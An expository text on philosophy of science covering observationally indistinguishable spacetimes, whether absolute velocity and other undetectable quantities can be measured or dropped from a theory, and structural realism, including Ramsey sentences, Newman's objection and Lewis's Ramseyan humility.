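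Norton prefers to call the result a form of indeterminism. In standard quantum mechanics, a complete description of a radioactive atom does not fix when it will decay. Similarly, a complete description of an observer's past light cone does not fix the rest of spacetime. When physicists discuss determinism in general relativity, they usually ask whether the state of the whole universe at one moment fixes everything else. In many spacetimes it does. But no observer can see the whole universe at one moment, so he thinks the past light cone is a better guide to what anyone could know.

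Much of this disagreement is verbal. Whether A and B count as rival theories depends on whether a description of one spacetime is a theory, and Norton admits that in special relativity a theory and a description of one spacetime are practically the same. Butterfield calls the result underdetermination but agrees with Norton about its content. In his view, it remains unsettled which of the possibilities allowed by general relativity is actual, but this casts no doubt on the theory itself.

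The definition of an inaccessible fact applies here whatever we call the situation. Let O(m) be everything in an observer's past light cone, and let q be the global structure of spacetime. The theorem provides two possibilities with the same O and different values of q, so q is inaccessible to her. The hypotheses "we live in A" and "we live in B" are usually not empirically equivalent, because someone in B might see a wormhole and refute "we live in A". The case resembles the box whose lamp is on only when both hidden bits are 1. People in A are like people who see the lamp off, who can never settle the question although a different observation would have settled it. With Malament's line and circle, by contrast, no possible observer could refute either hypothesis.

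An inaccessible fact can still be easy to guess, so none of this rules out that an observer in A has reason to believe she is in A. The substantive question is whether she does.

### Inductions against the rivals

Norton thinks ordinary inductions do favour the more familiar spacetimes. His simplest example is Minkowski spacetime, the gravity-free spacetime of special relativity, which has no beginning or end. Its rival is identical up to a certain moment and then stops. Observers in both have the same kind of past and have always found that each millisecond was followed by another. They can reasonably infer that this will always be so, which is true only in the full Minkowski spacetime.

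Nobody has seen a wormhole of the kind that links Manchak's copies either, so it seems reasonable to expect that nobody will. Norton also considers unrolling Malament's circular space into a circle 27 times as large, where everything happens 27 times. He chooses the space without duplicates, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses.

He then asks what justifies these inductions. Quantum mechanics supplies the probabilities itself. For example, a radioactive atom has a 50% chance of decaying within one half-life and about a 99.9% chance (1 − (½)¹⁰) of decaying within ten. General relativity assigns no probabilities to the ways of extending a past light cone, so the justification must come from elsewhere.

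The rule that whatever has always happened will go on happening cannot justify this inference, because the rule is false in general. People in a universe that will collapse in a "big crunch" have the same unbroken record of milliseconds. They could learn about the collapse from other evidence, but then the rule needs exceptions, and Norton fears that allowing for them will leave it with no content.

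Occam's razor is a fallible rule of thumb, and nobody has a clear account of what counts as simple. In Norton's ant example, the infinite sheet is the cylinder unrolled, so someone who used the razor to reject duplicates would choose the cylinder, although many people would call the flat sheet simpler. Norton thinks that stating the problem in terms of probability would not help, because the prior probabilities would have to come from the same doubtful principles.

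Norton's theory of induction holds that particular facts justify inductions, as the law of radioactive decay justifies the prediction about the atom. He cannot find a fact that justifies rejecting holes in spacetime. Nobody has noticed a hole, but this isn't evidence against them, since these holes leave no traces. A person whose path crossed one would cease to exist, then reappear on the far side with memories of the missing period.

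Some physicists have asked why the universe would end where it could have continued. Norton replies that if everything that could exist did exist, there would also be duplicates, which we should reject by Occam's razor. He still finds belief in the rival spacetimes completely unjustified but, by his own account, can't give a secure justification for rejecting them.

### Inference beyond the horizon

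McCoy (2015), in *Prediction in General Relativity*, is more confident. Scientists routinely rely on assumptions about what lies outside their past light cones. To predict next year's eclipse, astronomers must assume that nothing they cannot yet see will disturb the Moon. McCoy argues that this is no worse than assuming that Einstein's equation will hold tomorrow. Both assumptions extend a pattern beyond the evidence, so it is inconsistent to allow the one about laws and forbid the one about distant conditions.

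This argument defends prediction well, but it does less to settle the shape of spacetime. An observer who infers that matter is spread as evenly around distant events as around nearby ones has learned about the surroundings of each event. Her inference is compatible with Manchak's theorem, since every copy in the chain can share the even distribution. But she still has no reason to think that the distant regions fit together in one way rather than another. McCoy thinks our experience is evidence against holes that would upset predictions, because we have never seen the effects of one. But he agrees that how to justify assuming global properties remains an open problem.

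Cosmologists often go further and assume the cosmological principle, that the universe as a whole is roughly the same everywhere and in every direction on large scales. Butterfield reports that observations support the principle within our past light cone, on scales of about 300 million light years or more. By his rough estimate, a cube ten billion light years across contains about 30,000 boxes of that size, enough for a statistical test. He thinks extending the principle to the whole universe is very hard to justify. The cosmologist George Ellis compared anyone who does this to an ant on a sand dune in the Sahara that concludes the world consists of sand dunes.

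### Are the rivals physically reasonable?

Another way to defend A is to deny that B is a serious physical possibility. Fano and Cinti (2021), in *Careful with Those Scissors, Eugene! Against the Observational Indistinguishability of Spacetimes*, argue that Manchak's rival spacetimes have features that no physical process produced, which fits the intuition that somebody had to cut the slits. In their view, a spacetime can match a reasonable one around every event and still be unreasonable as a whole. Manchak accepts that the chain may be artificial, but says its purpose is to show that the argument from all possible observations to the global structure of spacetime fails.

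Linford (2026), in *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe*, constructs rivals from more physically reasonable parts. He starts with a simple expanding universe in which every path leads back to the Big Bang. He then replaces one of the connecting copies in the chain with a region where a cloud of dust erupts into empty space from a white hole, the time-reverse of a black hole. The resulting spacetime obeys Einstein's equation and contains no negative energy, but some paths in it go back for ever. Therefore, no observer in the original universe could establish by observation alone that all of spacetime had a beginning.

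Linford's universe still contains slits, so Fano and Cinti's objection seems to apply to it too. He agrees that such chains are implausible, but points out that even if each of many rivals is improbable, it may not be improbable that one of them is actual. This is correct, but the combined probability could still be low, and general relativity gives no way to calculate it.

The strength of the objection depends on how many rivals need slits or holes. Lesourd (2021), in *Observations and predictions from past lightcones*, shows that in some finite universes, an observer can eventually receive light from every part of space as it was at one moment. Einstein's equation then determines the rest of the spacetime, so any indistinguishable spacetime must be the same one, provided that it has no holes or time travel and meets some technical conditions. Manchak's chain does not meet these conditions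 because it has infinitely many holes. Malament's line and circle have no holes, and each makes sense as a universe without any cutting and rejoining of copies. Lesourd's result does not apply to them because no observer in them ever receives light from every part of space.

Rivals made only from pieces of our universe may also have to repeat some of those pieces. Manchak (2022) states that two spacetimes must be the same if they contain the same local surroundings and neither contains the same surroundings twice. So if no two events in our universe have exactly the same surroundings, a principle against repetition would rule out every such rival. But a rival that only has to obey the same laws can contain new material, so it need not repeat anything.

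### How much certainty knowledge requires

When the philosophy blog Leiter Reports linked to Manchak's 2025 article, a commenter named Tim objected that the theorem shows only that observations do not logically entail the structure of the universe. Observations also do not entail that the universe is more than three seconds old, yet people know that they were born and grew up. The dispute is partly about what "know" means. If knowledge requires certainty, nobody knows the global structure of spacetime or much else.

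Manchak replied that his theorem concerns more than logical consistency, because it still applies when an observer assumes that the laws she finds nearby hold everywhere. To determine the global shape of spacetime, she has to make a further assumption about spacetime as a whole, and he asks what could justify it. Tim's example does not answer this question, because we may be justified in dismissing a universe three seconds old without being justified in any view about whether space is finite.

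Another commenter, Mike, suggested a stronger kind of induction, in which an observer infers that whatever is true of her past light cone as a whole is true of everyone else's. Manchak agreed that this could establish some global facts. For example, if no past light cone contains a path that returns to its own past, no such path exists anywhere, because any such path would lie in someone's past light cone.

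Even this induction cannot distinguish Malament's line from his circle. Every past light cone on the line has an exact counterpart on the circle, and vice versa, so a generalisation about all past light cones is true of both or neither. An observer who prefers one has to rely on something else, such as simplicity, and Norton could not say why simplicity should be a guide to the shape of the universe.

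## Whether undetectable quantities should be dropped from a theory

Isaac Newton believed that space exists independently of the things in it, and that every object has an absolute velocity, its velocity through space itself. His own laws imply that nobody can tell what this velocity is. Physicists have since found a way to state the laws without it, and most regard the change as an improvement. But the collapses in GRW theory are also hidden, and the theory does not work without them, so inaccessibility alone does not justify dropping a quantity from a theory.

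### Adding the same velocity to everything

Murgueitio Ramírez (2024), in *Symmetries and Measurements*, writes Newton's law of gravity for a body at position r₁, attracted by a body of mass m₂ at position r₂, as

d²r₁/dt² = −Gm₂(r₁ − r₂)/|r₁ − r₂|³

The left side is the first body's acceleration, and the right side depends on the positions only through the difference between them. Giving both bodies an extra velocity v, which physicists call a boost, replaces r₁ with r₁ + vt and r₂ with r₂ + vt. The difference stays the same, and vt adds nothing to the acceleration because it grows at a steady rate, so the law still holds.

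For example, in units where G = 1, suppose two bodies with masses of 200 and 100 are a distance of 10 apart. They move in the same direction, with the lighter one in front, and a boost then adds 20 to both velocities.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity of the heavier body | 3 | 23 |
| Velocity of the lighter body | 5 | 25 |
| Relative velocity | 2 | 2 |
| Distance | 10 | 10 |
| Force (200 × 100/10²) | 200 | 200 |
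| Acceleration of the heavier body | 1 | 1 |
| Acceleration of the lighter body | −2 | −2 |

Only the absolute velocities differ. But if we added a constant acceleration a to both bodies, the left side of the law would increase by a while the right side stayed the same. The law would then be false, unless a uniform gravitational field accounted for the extra acceleration. Newton thought that some absolute motion can be detected. For example, the water in a spinning bucket climbs the sides even once it is turning with the bucket and is therefore at rest relative to it.

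The argument that boosts are undetectable has premises that are easy to overlook. In *Redundant Epistemic Symmetries*, Read and Møller-Nielsen point out that Newton tacitly assumed that masses and forces do not depend on absolute velocity. The argument also requires that nobody has a display of their absolute velocity in the corner of their visual field. Both assumptions fit everything else we know, but they could have been false.

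Van Fraassen's rival versions of Newton's theory are related by boosts, meaning that they give the whole universe different constant velocities. Newton hypothesised that the centre of the system of the world is at rest, but a version in which it moves at 100 kilometres a second predicts the same observations. Kyle Stanford would remove this velocity from the theory and believe everything else in it.

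This ends the rivalry, but it needs justification, because a quantity could exist even if nobody could detect it. Ismael and van Fraassen, in *Symmetry as a guide to superfluous theoretical structure*, compare unmeasurable quantities to "wheels which turn without turning anything". They also say that logic alone cannot show that a difference nobody can measure is physically unreal.

### Roberts's puzzle

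Boosts are symmetries of Newtonian mechanics because they leave its laws true. The same is true of moving everything five metres east, making everything happen an hour later and turning everything through the same angle. Roberts (2008), in *A Puzzle about Laws, Symmetries and Measurability*, notes that we could get the same list without mentioning laws, by asking which changes to space and time preserve every measurable quantity. It is unclear why the changes that preserve the laws should also be the ones that preserve what we can measure.

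Newton's laws relate measurable quantities, such as distances, masses and accelerations, so a change that preserves all of these cannot make the laws false. It is harder to explain why changes that keep the laws true also preserve the measurable quantities, because a change could alter several of them together in a way that still satisfies the laws.

The law of gravity on its own allows such a change. If every planet's orbit were four times as wide and took eight times as long, the planets would still obey the law, because the square of the period increases with the cube of the width (8² = 4³). Astronomers would notice immediately, since other forces hold their rulers together and drive their clocks. So a change can preserve a law and still be easy to detect. This does not contradict Roberts, who is concerned with Newtonian mechanics as a whole.

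One might answer that space and time in Newtonian mechanics lack the structure that would give absolute velocity a meaning. Roberts replies that physicists leave this structure out only because they have no use for it. If someone could measure absolute velocity, physicists would want to predict and explain the measurements, and would put the structure back. So anyone who gives this answer is already assuming that nobody can measure absolute velocity.

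Roberts offers a proof instead. Suppose the laws guarantee that a certain speedometer, when working, displays its absolute speed. If the whole world is boosted, the laws remain true, and the needle points to the same number because it has not moved relative to the dial. If the boost has not damaged the speedometer, the laws guarantee that this number is correct. But the absolute speed has changed, so the number cannot be correct both before and after the boost. The same proof works for any quantity that a symmetry changes, provided that symmetries never alter an instrument's reading or stop it from working.

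Roberts defends these conditions by considering what people can perceive and tell one another. He imagines Sally, who has an organ that senses her absolute speed and writes the result in a letter to Harry. A boost would change her speed without rearranging the ink on the paper, so she would send the same letter in infinitely many boosted worlds, and it would be false in nearly all of them. To report her speed reliably, she would need a special medium, such as blocks whose own absolute speeds encode the message. Human beings, unlike Sally, can put anything they perceive into a letter.

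This makes the match between laws and measurements less of a coincidence. But the explanation starts from a fact about human perception and communication, so it shows why creatures like us cannot measure absolute velocity, but not whether creatures like Sally could.

### Dasgupta's argument

Dasgupta (2016), in *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion*, asks what entitles physicists to draw conclusions about reality from symmetries. In his view, a symmetry is first a guide to what we can detect, and only then to what exists. The argument in the case of absolute velocity runs as follows.

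1. A boost of the whole universe leaves Newton's laws true and everything looking the same.
2. Therefore, nobody can detect absolute velocity.
3. Other things being equal, we should prefer theories without undetectable features.
4. There is a theory without absolute velocity that is otherwise as good as Newton's.
5. Therefore, we should conclude that absolute velocity is not real.

The first premise refers to appearances because, as the planets show, a change that preserves a law may still be detectable. Dasgupta therefore includes sameness of appearance in the definition of a symmetry. He suggests defining sameness of appearance by how things look to people, or by which simple sentences observers would accept on the spot. He avoids defining it by a list of physical quantities, such as distances, that a symmetry must preserve. That would be circular, because physicists use symmetries to work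 out which quantities determine what we observe.

The premise about an alternative theory is why Dasgupta thinks Newton was rational to believe in absolute velocity even though he knew it was undetectable. The only alternative Newton knew of was that all motion is relative to other objects, and he had good reason to think this could not explain the bucket experiment.

The theory he needed came later. It uses Galilean spacetime, in which there is a fact about whether an object is accelerating but no fact about whether two events an hour apart happened in the same place. A train therefore has a velocity relative to the ground, but none relative to space. The theory keeps absolute acceleration, so it can still explain the bucket.

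The rule of economy is the most disputable premise. It might give us a reason not to assert that absolute velocity exists, but denying that it exists is a further step. A constructive empiricist could use the Galilean theory for convenience and have no opinion about whether absolute velocity exists. Realists can deny that it exists if they treat simplicity as a sign of truth.

Read and Møller-Nielsen accept the rule as a reason to look for a better theory, but see nothing absurd in undetectable facts. They point out that a Newtonian who believes in absolute velocity has a good explanation of why nobody can detect it, which is that observers have access only to relative distances and velocities.

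Read and Møller-Nielsen's main objection is that the appeal to symmetry adds nothing to Dasgupta's argument. If a symmetry leaves appearances unchanged by definition, we cannot know that a change is a symmetry until we know that nobody could detect it, and the rule of economy is then enough to reach Dasgupta's conclusion. They compare defining symmetry this way to explaining why induction is rational by saying that it is part of what "rational" means. Physicists usually define symmetries by their effect on equations or physical quantities, and the original question was why symmetries in that sense are a guide to reality. Read and Møller-Nielsen would keep the physicists' definitions and argue separately, for each symmetry, that it changes nothing observable.

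The objection is correct about the logic of the argument, which therefore depends on answering Roberts's puzzle in each case. Symmetries can still help physicists find candidates for deletion. A few lines of algebra show that boosts preserve the law of gravity, and a physicist can then ask whether anyone could detect a boost.

Read and Møller-Nielsen also think answers to this question are provisional, because scientists rely partly on their theories to work out what they are observing. For example, Newtonians thought they could directly observe the distance between two events, but according to relativity, that distance depends on the observer's state of motion.

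### The speedometer on the railway

In 2020 Ben Middleton and Sebastián Murgueitio Ramírez challenged the claim that nobody could measure absolute velocity in a Newtonian world. They imagined a world in which a car with an ordinary speedometer drives along a road that is always at absolute rest. Murgueitio Ramírez later retold the example with a train on a railway, where the train's speedometer shows REST when it is parked and MOVING when it is not. Because the railway never moves, the speedometer always shows correctly whether the train is moving through space. He and Middleton argue that such a speedometer therefore measures absolute motion, even though its mechanism responds only to motion along the rails.

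By Roberts's standard, the train's speedometer does not measure motion through space, because Newton's laws also allow a boosted world in which everything moves at an extra 50 kilometres an hour. In that world, a parked train is moving through space while its speedometer shows REST. Middleton and Murgueitio Ramírez object that this standard would disqualify every instrument. Thermometers measure temperature, even though the laws allow a working thermometer to undergo a freak fluctuation just as someone reads it.

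They propose a counterfactual account of measurement. An instrument measures a quantity if its reading varies with that quantity and would still have varied with it had the quantity been different. A supermarket scale that shows 1 kilogram for a bag of apples meets these conditions if it would have shown half a kilogram for half as many.

To apply this to the parked train, we must ask what the speedometer would have shown if the train had been moving through space. Philosophers often answer such questions by considering the nearest possible world in which the supposition is true, meaning the one most like the actual world. Middleton and Murgueitio Ramírez think that in the nearest such world the train moves along a railway that is still at rest, so the speedometer shows MOVING. They compare this to the way we imagine a change in the patient, not in the whole universe, when we ask what a thermometer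 would show if a patient were one degree warmer.

Jacobs (2020), in *Absolute Velocities Are Unmeasurable*, replies that this account of measurement is unreasonable and would not make absolute velocity measurable anyway. He suggests that the nearest world is the one most similar in everything observable. A boosted world is observably identical to the original, so its speedometer still shows REST. Jacobs also rejects the comparison with temperature. Scientists think temperature is detectable and absolute motion is not, so we can't use their practice with thermometers to answer questions about absolute motion.

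He adds a condition, based on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, that the reading must stay the same in all nearby worlds where the quantity has its actual value. Suppose the train stayed at absolute rest while the railway slid along beneath it. The speedometer would show MOVING, so it fails the condition if that world is nearby.

Middleton and Murgueitio Ramírez (2022), in *Absolute velocities are measurable*, defend their original argument, saying that the thermometer shows how people answer counterfactual questions in general, not what scientists believe about absolute motion. Murgueitio Ramírez adds that judging the nearness of possible worlds by their observable similarity to ours is known to give wrong answers. Kit Fine's well-known example is the claim that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a war. A world in which the button failed and nothing happened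 would be far more like ours, but that does not make the claim false.

Jacobs's arguments also seem to require different standards of nearness. If boosted worlds are the nearest because they look identical to the original, infinitely many of them are nearer than the world with the sliding railway. That world would then be remote, so Jacobs could not use it to show that the speedometer fails his extra condition. He could reply that the speedometer fails on either standard, but he would then have to show, without relying on observable similarity, that a sliding railway is a nearby possibility.

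The dispute therefore depends on which alternatives an instrument has to rule out. If an instrument must be right in every situation the laws allow, the speedometer fails, but so does every thermometer. If it only has to be right in nearby situations, thermometers pass, and so does the speedometer, provided a moving railway counts as remote. Newton's laws apply equally to a railway at rest and one in steady motion, so the only reason to count a moving railway as remote is the story's stipulation that the railway never moves.

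In a footnote, Roberts allows a strong statistical correlation in place of a guarantee. This would readmit thermometers, since freak fluctuations are rare. It would probably exclude the speedometer, because absolute rest is only one of infinitely many velocities the railway could have had. But a correlation across possible worlds requires a probability for each velocity, which Newton's laws do not supply.

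### What the passengers can know

Joanna Luc approaches the question from the passengers' point of view. In her view, people can measure a quantity with an instrument only if they have reasons, ultimately based on observation, to believe that its readings track the quantity. She draws on Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer, which scientists could not begin to develop until they had observed a difference between at least two temperatures. Luc argues that scientists cannot begin this way with absolute velocity, because a boost can give an object any absolute velocity without making an observable difference.

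Murgueitio Ramírez answers that in the world with the railway, the train's absolute velocity makes an observable difference, because the speedometer shows REST when that velocity is zero and MOVING otherwise. He says Luc's argument works only if the passengers cannot have good reasons to believe that the railway is at rest. He doubts this, because intelligent people once had reasons for thinking that the Earth does not move, and being wrong did not make all their reasons bad.

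This reply works for passengers who have never heard of Newton. But a passenger who understands his laws knows that all her observations would have been the same if the railway had been moving steadily, so it is hard to see how those observations could be evidence that the railway is at rest. She might still believe it is at rest, on the grounds that rest seems simpler than motion at some particular speed, but that reason is not based on observation.

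Physicists may have a more limited claim in mind. Murgueitio Ramírez takes it to be that nobody sealed inside a ship can measure its absolute motion with the equipment on board. Galileo described experiments below deck on a ship, and Newton's own version concerns bodies enclosed in a given space. All the accounts of measurement agree on this limited claim. The speedometer gets around this limit only because it responds to something outside the train.

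Neither side denies that boosted worlds look the same to the people in them. Absolute velocity is therefore still inaccessible, even if the speedometer measures it. A passenger who sees the speedometer read REST cannot learn whether she is in the world where the reading is right. If Dasgupta means "undetectable" in this sense, the speedometer does not undermine his argument.

### When deletion leaves a theory standing

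Cowan and Tumulka contrast absolute velocity with the collapses in GRW theory. Deleting absolute velocity from Newtonian mechanics leaves a simpler theory, but deleting the collapses from GRW destroys the theory, because without them pointers would not have definite positions.

Absolute velocity and GRW collapses differ in their effects. In Newtonian mechanics, adding the same velocity to every object makes no difference to how the distances between them change. In GRW, a collapse alters the wave function, and with it the probabilities of what happens next, even though nobody can reliably detect the collapse. Ismael and van Fraassen's metaphor of idle wheels therefore fits absolute velocity but not collapses.

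This suggests that we may drop an inaccessible quantity if we have a theory whose laws don't use it, that makes the same predictions, and that is at least as simple and explanatory as the original. Absolute velocity meets this standard because Newton's laws can be stated in Galilean spacetime, which doesn't define absolute velocity.

The absolute level of electric potential also seems to be something a theory can drop. A voltmeter compares an object's potential with that of something else, such as the ground, so raising every potential in the universe by 10 volts would change no reading. Physicists can describe the same situation with electric fields, which depend only on differences in potential.

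The collapses fail the test. Without them, only the standard equation of quantum mechanics is left, and it allows pointers to be in two places at once. Supporters of the many-worlds interpretation accept this equation and say that each possible result of an experiment occurs in a separate branch of reality. But many-worlds is a rival to GRW, not a simplified version of it, because an experiment could in principle tell the two apart.

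The requirement that the new theory have its own laws is meant to exclude trivial deletions. For example, someone could use Kukla's simplest recipe to say that everything observable happens as if there were collapses, but that there are none.

Some philosophers think we can simply declare that Newtonian descriptions related by a boost describe the same situation. Read and Møller-Nielsen object that this does not explain what that situation is like. A theory set in Galilean spacetime does, since it describes a world with accelerations but no absolute velocities.

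It may not be obvious what to delete. Ismael and van Fraassen observe that a machine may have two parts, each of which can do the other's job, so that we can remove either but not both. Similarly, the two bodies' velocities of 3 and 5 are each inaccessible, but we cannot just cross out both, because we would also lose the relative velocity of 2, which is measurable. The new theory has to treat relative velocity as a quantity in its own right.

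Newton could define acceleration as the rate at which absolute velocity changes, whereas Galilean spacetime needs a separate standard of unaccelerated motion. Most physicists think dropping absolute velocity is worth this small complication, but in other cases it might be less clear which theory is simpler.

The result of the test also depends on which theories people have thought of. Absolute velocity failed it in Newton's time and passes today, though the world has not changed in the relevant respect. A quantity may seem indispensable now only because no one has yet found a theory that does without it.

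Even a correct application of the test can lead to a false belief. If someone in the world with the stationary railway knew about Galilean spacetime, she would drop absolute velocity from her physics, and she would be wrong, because in her world the railway is at absolute rest. Her predictions would be as good as before, and no observation would ever reveal the mistake. Van Fraassen could say that she never needed an opinion about absolute velocity. A realist who follows Dasgupta has to accept that a reasonable rule can produce errors that nobody can ever correct.

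## Knowing how things are related without knowing what they are

Newtonian mechanics without absolute velocity describes only how bodies move relative to one another. Epistemic structural realists hold that all scientific knowledge of unobservable things has a similar limit. In their view, we can learn how such things are related, but not what they are in themselves.

### Fresnel's equations without the ether

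According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, John Worrall brought this position into current philosophy of science in 1989 to do justice to two opposing arguments. One is the argument from the success of science. The other is the pessimistic induction: scientists have discarded many successful theories, so they will probably discard ours too.

Worrall's main example is the work of Augustin Fresnel, who calculated in the early nineteenth century how much light a surface reflects. For light that vibrates parallel to a sheet of glass, his equation is

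R/I = −sin(i − r)/sin(i + r)

Here I and R are the amplitudes of the incoming and reflected light, and i and r are the angles the ray makes with the perpendicular in air and in glass. A ray that strikes ordinary glass at 45° bends to about 28°, which makes R/I about −0.30. Brightness depends on the square of the amplitude, so the glass reflects about 9% of the light.

Fresnel thought that the amplitudes measured vibrations of the ether. In James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory, which replaced Fresnel's, they measure the strength of a field. Both theories contain the same equation, so both give 9%. Worrall concluded that Fresnel's predictions succeeded because he was right about the structure of light, even though he was completely wrong about its nature.

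Few cases are this tidy. Newton's equations, for example, survive in general relativity only as an approximation that holds in certain conditions. Worrall thinks this is enough, but Michael Redhead, who also supports structural realism, doubts that structure always survives a change of theory. The order in which one multiplies position and momentum, for instance, affects the answer in quantum mechanics but not in classical mechanics. Stathis Psillos instead objects that more than structure survived, because Fresnel's derivation also relied on the conservation of energy, which physicists still accept. Some structural realists reply that this principle is itself structural, so they need to explain what they mean by "structural".

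Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, define a structure as a set of objects with one or more relations among them, where a relation is just a list of the objects it holds between. Three people of different heights and three books of different prices have the same structure, because "taller than" and "more expensive than" both give a list of the form (a, b), (b, c), (a, c). Someone who knew only the structure would know that the relation puts three things in order, but not whether it concerns height, price or anything else. On this definition, structural realists know no more about what the hidden relations are than about what the hidden objects are.

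### Ramsey sentences

Many structural realists state what they believe with a device invented by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Consider a small theory, adapted from an example by Grover Maxwell:

A different radium atom triggers each click of this Geiger counter.

Anyone can hear a click, but "radium atom" and "triggers" are theoretical terms. To form the Ramsey sentence, we replace each theoretical term with a variable and claim that something fills its place:

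There are a property X and a relation Y such that, for each click, a different thing with X stands in Y to it.

In symbols, the theory T(radium, triggers, click) becomes the Ramsey sentence ∃X∃Y T(X, Y, click), where ∃ means "there is". The Ramsey sentence has exactly the same observable consequences as the theory. It follows from the theory but doesn't imply it. Someone who believes the Ramsey sentence still believes in something unobservable, without saying what it is.

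Ramsey sentences can also end some disputes between empirically equivalent theories. In the earlier example of the box with a lamp, the box contains a spring according to one theory and a magnet according to another. Replacing the theoretical terms turns both into the claim that the box contains something with two states, one when the lamp is on and the other when it is off. A structural realist can believe this without having an opinion about whether the box contains a spring or a magnet.

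### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised an objection to an earlier version of structural realism, which Bertrand Russell had defended in *The Analysis of Matter*. Russell argued that we perceive only the effects of physical objects on our minds. He assumed that the relations among our perceptions mirror relations among their causes, and concluded that we can infer the structure of the physical world from the structure of experience, but nothing more about it.

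Suppose all we know about some hidden things is that there are three of them and that some relation puts them in order. For a spoon, a cloud and a cathedral, we can list the pairs (spoon, cloud), (cloud, cathedral) and (spoon, cathedral). Under the definition above, this list is a relation, and it puts the three things in order. We can make such a list for any three things, so the claim about order adds nothing to the claim that there are three. Newman concluded that if we know only the structure of the world, we know little more than how many things it contains.

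Russell conceded the point in a letter. He said he had not really meant that our knowledge is purely structural, since he had also assumed that perceptions are continuous in space and time with their causes.

The objection applies to Ramsey sentences too. Suppose the Geiger counter has clicked three times. Choose any three unobservable things, such as three neutrinos on the far side of the galaxy. Let X be the property of being one of those three, and let Y be a list that pairs each neutrino with a different click. The Ramsey sentence is then true, even if no radium exists. It would be false only if there were fewer than three unobservable things.

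William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived the objection in 1985, and Jeffrey Ketland later proved a general version. In Ketland's version, a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory allows a possibility that matches the world in everything observable and in the number of unobservable things. A constructive empiricist already believes the part about observable things, so the structural realist seems to add only a claim about how many unobservable things there are.

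### What the replies cost

Worrall and Elie Zahar reply that Newman's objection works against Russell only because Russell applied structuralism to the whole external world. If observational terms keep their ordinary meanings, a Ramsey sentence can be false. For example, a theory that predicts a click every minute is false if the counter stays silent, whatever X and Y are. This is true, but Ketland's theorem already allows for it. Fixing the meaning of "click" makes the truth of the Ramsey sentence depend on the clicks, but places no further constraint on their causes.

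A bolder version of this reply fixes the meaning of every relation we can sometimes observe, even when it holds between unobservable things. "Larger than", for example, means the same thing for molecules as for melons. If "triggers" is such a relation, the distant neutrinos no longer satisfy the Ramsey sentence, because they do not trigger the clicks. But "radium atom" could still stand for any property shared by the things that trigger the clicks. Peter Ainsworth proved a theorem like Ketland's for this version of the reply. This version therefore gives no knowledge of relations we never observe, which structural realists most wanted to describe.

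A more direct reply is that an arbitrary list of neutrinos and clicks is not a real relation. The philosopher David Lewis held that some properties are natural, meaning that things that share them really resemble each other. Electric charge may be natural, while being one of three chosen neutrinos is not. If X and Y have to be natural, the Ramsey sentence is again a substantial claim about the unobservable world.

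Newman considered a similar idea. He thought that only importance could separate real relations from fictitious ones, and that it would be absurd to treat importance as a basic feature of the world. Psillos adds that we cannot tell which relations are natural without knowing more than structure. Psillos's objection seems too strong, since a person can believe that some natural relation has a certain structure without knowing which relation it is. But that belief is not purely structural, and nothing she observes shows that the hidden relations are natural.

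Chakravartty (2004), in *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism*, makes a larger concession. He identifies structures with relations between causal properties, such as mass and charge, which dispose things to behave in particular ways. Newman's objection does not arise, because these are specific relations between specific properties. But anyone who knows that a body's mass disposes it to resist a push already knows something about its nature. David Papineau complained that a restriction to structure in such a broad sense is no restriction at all. Chakravartty answers that careful realists already limit their beliefs to the causal structure of the world, whether or not they call themselves structuralists. He may be right about that, but his position abandons the original idea that the natures of unobservable things are unknowable.

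### Two properties that exchange roles

Even if we know that natural properties fill the places in a Ramsey sentence, we may not know which ones. Lewis argued in "Ramseyan Humility" that we can never find out. He supposed physicists had finished their work and had a true theory of all the fundamental properties, so he was not worried, as Worrall was, that scientists might replace their theories.

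Lewis then considered the Ramsey sentence of this final theory. Without the theoretical terms, the language can still report every possible observation, so any observation that supports the theory supports its Ramsey sentence equally well. But different properties could have made the same Ramsey sentence true, and Lewis concludes that "no possible observation can tell us which one is actual" (quoted in Schaffer 2005, *Quiddistic Knowledge*).

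Suppose a property P makes like things repel each other, and a property Q makes things hard to accelerate. We call P "charge" and Q "mass". Lewis's argument relies on possible worlds like these:

| World | Makes like things repel | Makes things hard to accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Ours | P | Q |
| Roles exchanged | Q | P |
| Alien property | R | Q |

In the second world, everything that has P here has Q instead, and everything that has Q here has P instead, to the same degree. The laws that govern P and Q are also swapped. In the third world, an alien property R, which nothing in our world has, plays the role that P plays here. In all three worlds, electrons repel each other and every instrument gives the same readings.

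The argument assumes that a property could have played a different role from the one it actually plays. Philosophers call whatever makes it the same property in both roles its quiddity, and the view that properties have quiddities is quidditism.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory of meaning, which Lewis made precise, on which a theoretical term means whatever plays a certain role. On this theory, "charge makes like things repel" is true in all three worlds, so we can know that it is true without knowing which property charge is or which of the worlds we live in. In the same way, everyone knows that Jack the Ripper committed the Whitechapel murders, but nobody knows who he was.

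Ann Whittle objects that Lewis sets too high a standard for identifying a property. *A partial defense of Ramseyan humility* replies that his standard captures at least one legitimate sense of "identify". The Ripper case supports this, because the police could refer to the murderer and list his crimes but had not, in an ordinary sense, identified him.

In *Lewisian quidditism, humility, and diffidence*, Curtis (2016) finds that Lewis's version of the argument from exchanged roles seems to conflict with his other views, but thinks it can be restated to fit them. Lewis also assumed that ordinary language can name fundamental properties only as the players of roles. In *Humility and Constraints on O-Language*, Leuenberger (2010) argues that Lewis demands too much of ordinary language, and that his arguments fail regardless of what is true about knowledge and properties.

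### Kant and things in themselves

Lewis took the word "humility" from Rae Langton's 1998 book on Immanuel Kant. Langton reads Kant's claim that we cannot know things in themselves as a claim about intrinsic properties, the ones a thing has regardless of its relations to anything else. Many other readers take it to mean that the objects we know depend on our minds. On Langton's reading, Kant argued that we learn about things only through their effects on us, which show us their powers. But a thing's powers do not follow from its intrinsic properties, since God could have given the same thing different powers. So we cannot learn anything about a thing's intrinsic properties from its powers.

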